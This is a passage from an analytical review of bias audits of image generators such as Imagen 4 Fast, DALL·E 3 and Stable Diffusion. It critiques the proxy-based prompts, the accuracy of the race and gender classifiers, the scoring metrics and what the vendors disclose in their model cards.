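Mucher and colleagues never name a race in a prompt. They use three proxies, which are facts about a person that correlate with race and for which the census publishes racial breakdowns:

- an occupation, as in "A person who works as a software developer"
- a place, as in "A person from Baltimore"
- a surname, as in "A person with the last name Charles"

The researchers took the idea of using proxies for race from US anti-discrimination law, where direct evidence of intent is often missing. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of national-origin discrimination in employment, and refusing mortgages by neighbourhood can be evidence of racial discrimination in lending. Courts also examine oddly shaped voting districts that separate mostly minority neighbourhoods from others. The researchers argue that a public body can use such an audit with less legal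 risk than one that demands set racial proportions. The proxies remove race from the prompts, but the audit still uses Gemini to assign a race to every image. The researchers respond that US courts treat classifying people to investigate discrimination differently from classifying them to hand out benefits.

Prompts that use a proxy for demographics, such as a city, let an audit test whether the proportions in the output change when the target changes. Direct prompts can't test this. "A Black person" tests whether the generator follows an instruction, and "a person" gives one set of proportions to compare with one target. Suppose one city is 20% Black and another is 60% Black, and a generator makes 40% of the people from each city Black. Its average across the two cities is correct, but its share is 20 points too high for the first city and 20 points too low for the second.

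Imagen 4 Fast underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. The gaps were largest for places and surnames with a Black share above 40%. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images as Black, about 1%. For occupations, Imagen overrepresented white people by 20%.

The surname results are more mixed. All three generators came within 0.1 of the census for Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which are strongly tied to a national origin. They underrepresented Black people for names such as Charles, which many Black Americans have but which are not tied to a particular country. A direct prompt for a Black person would not have revealed this underrepresentation.

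The researchers built their prompts from 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, choosing those in which each racial group is most strongly represented. This wide range of targets helps find failures, but the average over these prompts doesn't describe the output for typical user requests. Every prompt also asked for a neutral ID-style portrait of one person facing the camera. This makes faces easier to classify, but the proportions could be different in ordinary scenes.

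### The classifiers and their validation

Luo and colleagues did the most thorough validation of the three. They compared five models on 1,000 generated images labelled by ten annotators of varied backgrounds. The best, a small vision-language model called Mini-InternVL, was right about race 74.3% of the time before fine-tuning on FairFace and 98.6% afterwards. Luo and colleagues rejected ordinary face classifiers because these can confuse the main subject with people in the background.

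CLIP was much less accurate in their test than in the one by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, although both used generated images and nearly the same four racial groups. Its accuracy was 71.4% compared with 95.3% for race, and 87.2% compared with 99.9% for gender. The gap evidently comes from differences in the images, and perhaps in the wording given to CLIP, so an accuracy figure from one audit can't be assumed to hold for another.

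The 98.6% figure has two weaknesses. The researchers report it only for all races combined, so readers can't build the confusion matrix that the standard correction needs. The validation images also covered all races, sexes and ages, but in the paper's example, neutral prompts produced mostly young white people. To get enough images of the rarer groups, the researchers probably had to name those groups in the prompts, which tends to produce faces that are easy to classify.

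If the classifier returns "unknown" or finds no valid subject, the pipeline queries it again and eventually discards the image. Luo and colleagues don't report how many images they discarded. They left out a Hispanic category because Hispanic people vary too much in appearance, so a person who looks Latino is either assigned to one of the other four groups or not counted. Discarding such images can distort the proportions in the same way as a face detector's omissions.

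The main gap in the audit by Mucher and colleagues is the accuracy of labels for rare groups. They checked Gemini's labels on a random sample of 300 of the 45,000 images, which would contain on average about one of the 172 Imagen 4 Fast images that Gemini labelled Black. The sample therefore can't show how accurate those labels are. Only a very high error rate could explain away a share of 1%, but the exact figure is uncertain. OpenAI cites FairFace for its racial categories and the Monk scale for skin tone, but doesn't say what assigned the labels or how often they were right.

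### How to read the scores

The main score in BiasIG treats the generated and target proportions as two lists of numbers, p and q, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

score = ½ × (p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) + 1)

One score is the cosine similarity between the generated and target proportions, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 100. Proportions are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0 and the score can't fall below 50. For two groups with an equal target, the lowest possible score is 85.4, which a generator gets if it draws only men. A generator that draws 90% women gets 89.0.

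The published scores therefore make the models look closer to their targets than they are. Stable Diffusion XL, the best of the eight ordinary models, scored 89.32 overall, and PixArt-Σ, the worst, scored 82.35. These scores average sex, race and age, and the lowest possible score is lower for attributes with more groups. The compression also makes improvements look smaller. A prompt-rewriting method called PreciseDebias raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 86.64 to 93.44, which the researchers describe as a 7.8% improvement. With two groups and an equal target, the same rise would be a change from a split of about 96/4 to about 78/22.

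A second score, the manifestation factor, is meant to separate two causes of imbalance. The researchers compare pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor". If a model draws too many white people for both, they call it ignorance, because the model defaults to the majority group regardless of the prompt. If it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", they call it discrimination. The factor starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0 for ignorance and towards 1 for discrimination, by an amount that depends on the squared gaps from the target. All eight models scored between 0.62 and 0.66, and the researchers conclude that the models' bias can't be due only to a shortage of training images of some groups.

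Whether a result counts as discrimination or ignorance depends on the target. Suppose 90% of a generator's rich people and 60% of its poor people are white. This counts as discrimination if the target is 75%, because one share is above it and the other below. Lowering the target to 50% changes the label to ignorance, because both shares are then too high, even though the generator links wealth with being white just as strongly. The 30-point difference between the shares would measure this link better because it needs no target.

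Luo and colleagues also report that using one image per prompt instead of eight changed their results by only 0.97%. If they scored each prompt separately, a single image would score 85.4 against an equal two-way target whichever group it showed, so the comparison makes sense only if they combine images from several prompts or repetitions. They seem to do this, because their percentages for "an attractive person" all fit a total of 320 images, or 40 sets of eight.

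The confidence intervals published by Mucher and colleagues cover only part of the uncertainty. For Flux Schnell, the average distance from the census is 0.310, with a 95% interval from 0.309 to 0.320. The average is almost at the bottom of the interval, probably because the researchers resampled the images, which adds chance error and increases the distance. The interval is also very narrow given how much the results vary between prompts. Their standard deviation across prompts is 0.174, so the margin for a new set of 150 similar prompts would be about ±0.028. With either margin, Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast (0.312) are tied, and Stable Diffusion is clearly further from the census than both.

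Chance accounts for only a small part of these distances. With 100 images per prompt and five groups making up, say, 60%, 19%, 13%, 6% and 2% of the target, a generator that sampled from exactly those proportions would still have an average distance of about 0.06.

### What 20 images per prompt can show

OpenAI used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and generated 20 images for each. It reported each group's overall share, the proportion of prompts whose images included more than one group, and the Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (equal shares). The table gives the results for prompts about one person.

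| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share male | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Share white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Share with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

The gender entropy is more informative than the overall share. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27, so OpenAI must have computed the entropy for each prompt and then averaged. The low average means most prompts were much more one-sided than 79/21, and 54% of the prompts produced 20 people of the same gender.

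The proportion of prompts that produce more than one group is less reliable, because a single image from a second group is enough for a prompt to count. If 5% of the people generated for a prompt are women, a set of 20 images has a 64% chance of including at least one woman. Classifier errors can also make a prompt count. If a generator draws only men and the classifier labels 2% of them as women, about a third of prompts with 20 images each would appear to produce both genders. If a generator draws only one race and the classifier mislabels 5% of the people, 64% of such prompts would appear to produce more than one race.

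OpenAI publishes no labelling error rates, but DALL·E 3's results put a rough limit on them. If errors were independent and equally common for every prompt, mislabelling more than about 2% of images by gender would have pushed DALL·E 3's figure above the reported 35%. For race, the limit is nearly 4%. Errors within those limits could still account for much of the apparent variety in both generators. The improvement between the two is more trustworthy, particularly for race, where the share of white people also fell by 23 points.

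For prompts about groups of people, such as "generate an image of three construction workers", the newer generator's output was close to balanced on gender, at 56% male and 44% female. DALL·E 3's output was 61% male and 35% female. Those figures add up to 96%, although OpenAI says it adjusted all the numbers to sum to 100%.

### Effects that single-attribute scores miss

Luo and colleagues found that naming one attribute in a prompt can change the proportions of another. When they asked SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, for a tennis player, 50.9% of the players were women. The share was 40.0% for a Black tennis player, 35.3% for an East Asian one, and 21.9% for a South Asian one. A debiasing method that adds racial terms to prompts could therefore balance race while making the gender split worse, and an audit that measured only race would miss the problem.

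Only Mucher and colleagues measured anything within groups, and their results for the surname Kim show why this matters. Imagen 4 Fast came close to the census proportions for Kim, but the researchers single out Kim, Nguyen and Tran for how alike the images were. The homogeneity gap for Kim was 0.237.

### What newer system and model cards report

In 2025 OpenAI named entropy and the frequency of mixed output as "key metrics for measuring progress" on gender. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, report neither these metrics nor any other demographic figures. Both focus on whether the safety system stops images that violate OpenAI's policies. For the larger of the two Images 2.5 models, 1.09% of prompts designed to produce such images produced one despite the safeguards.

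Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialised teams evaluated representation, but gives no metric, target or result. Mucher and colleagues later found few Black people in the output of this model family. *Imagen 3*, the report on the previous version, included demographic measurements.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) report detailed quality ratings, based on people's choices between pairs of images, but no demographic figures. The company's product page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana 2, mentions evaluations of representation. Google DeepMind may well have demographic figures, but nobody outside the company can check them.

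These findings don't cover the latest releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists an October 2026 card for Nano Banana 2.1, and OpenAI released another image model in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, so even a small imbalance in their defaults could affect a great many images.

### How much one published figure supports

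Luo and colleagues report that 78.75% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for the prompt "an attractive person" were white. Without the classifier's accuracy for each race, an evaluator can't apply the usual correction to this figure but can still put bounds on the true share.

1. **Sampling.** If the total was 320 images, 252 of them were labelled white. The 95% margin is ±4.5 points, so the measured share could be anywhere from 74.3% to 83.2%.
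2. **Errors.** An accuracy of 98.6% on 1,000 validation images means 14 mistakes. If the set had 250 images of each race, the worst cases put all 14 mistakes in one race.
3. **Highest true share.** Suppose all 14 were white people labelled as something else. The classifier then recognises 94.4% of white people and never labels anyone else white. The corrected share is 0.7875 / 0.944 = 83.4%.
4. **Lowest true share.** Suppose instead that all 14 belonged to one other race and were labelled white, and that everyone else the generator draws is of that race. The classifier then labels 5.6% of them white, and the corrected share is (0.7875 − 0.056) / 0.944 = 77.5%.
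5. **Both together.** Applying the same corrections to the ends of the sampling interval gives a range from 73% to 88%.

The true proportion could therefore lie anywhere in a 15-point range, even though the figure is published to two decimal places. Chance variation in the number of validation mistakes would widen the range, and so would faces that are harder to classify than the validation images. Luo and colleagues did not publish the classifier's error rates for each race, but they could calculate them from labels they already have. Those rates would narrow the range to about ten points.

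The range is still narrow enough to compare with Stable Diffusion XL, whose reported share is 94.69%. The same calculation puts its true share between 92% and 100%. The two ranges don't overlap, so Stable Diffusion XL drew a larger share of attractive people as white than its predecessor, even if the classifier's mistakes exaggerated the difference as much as they could have.
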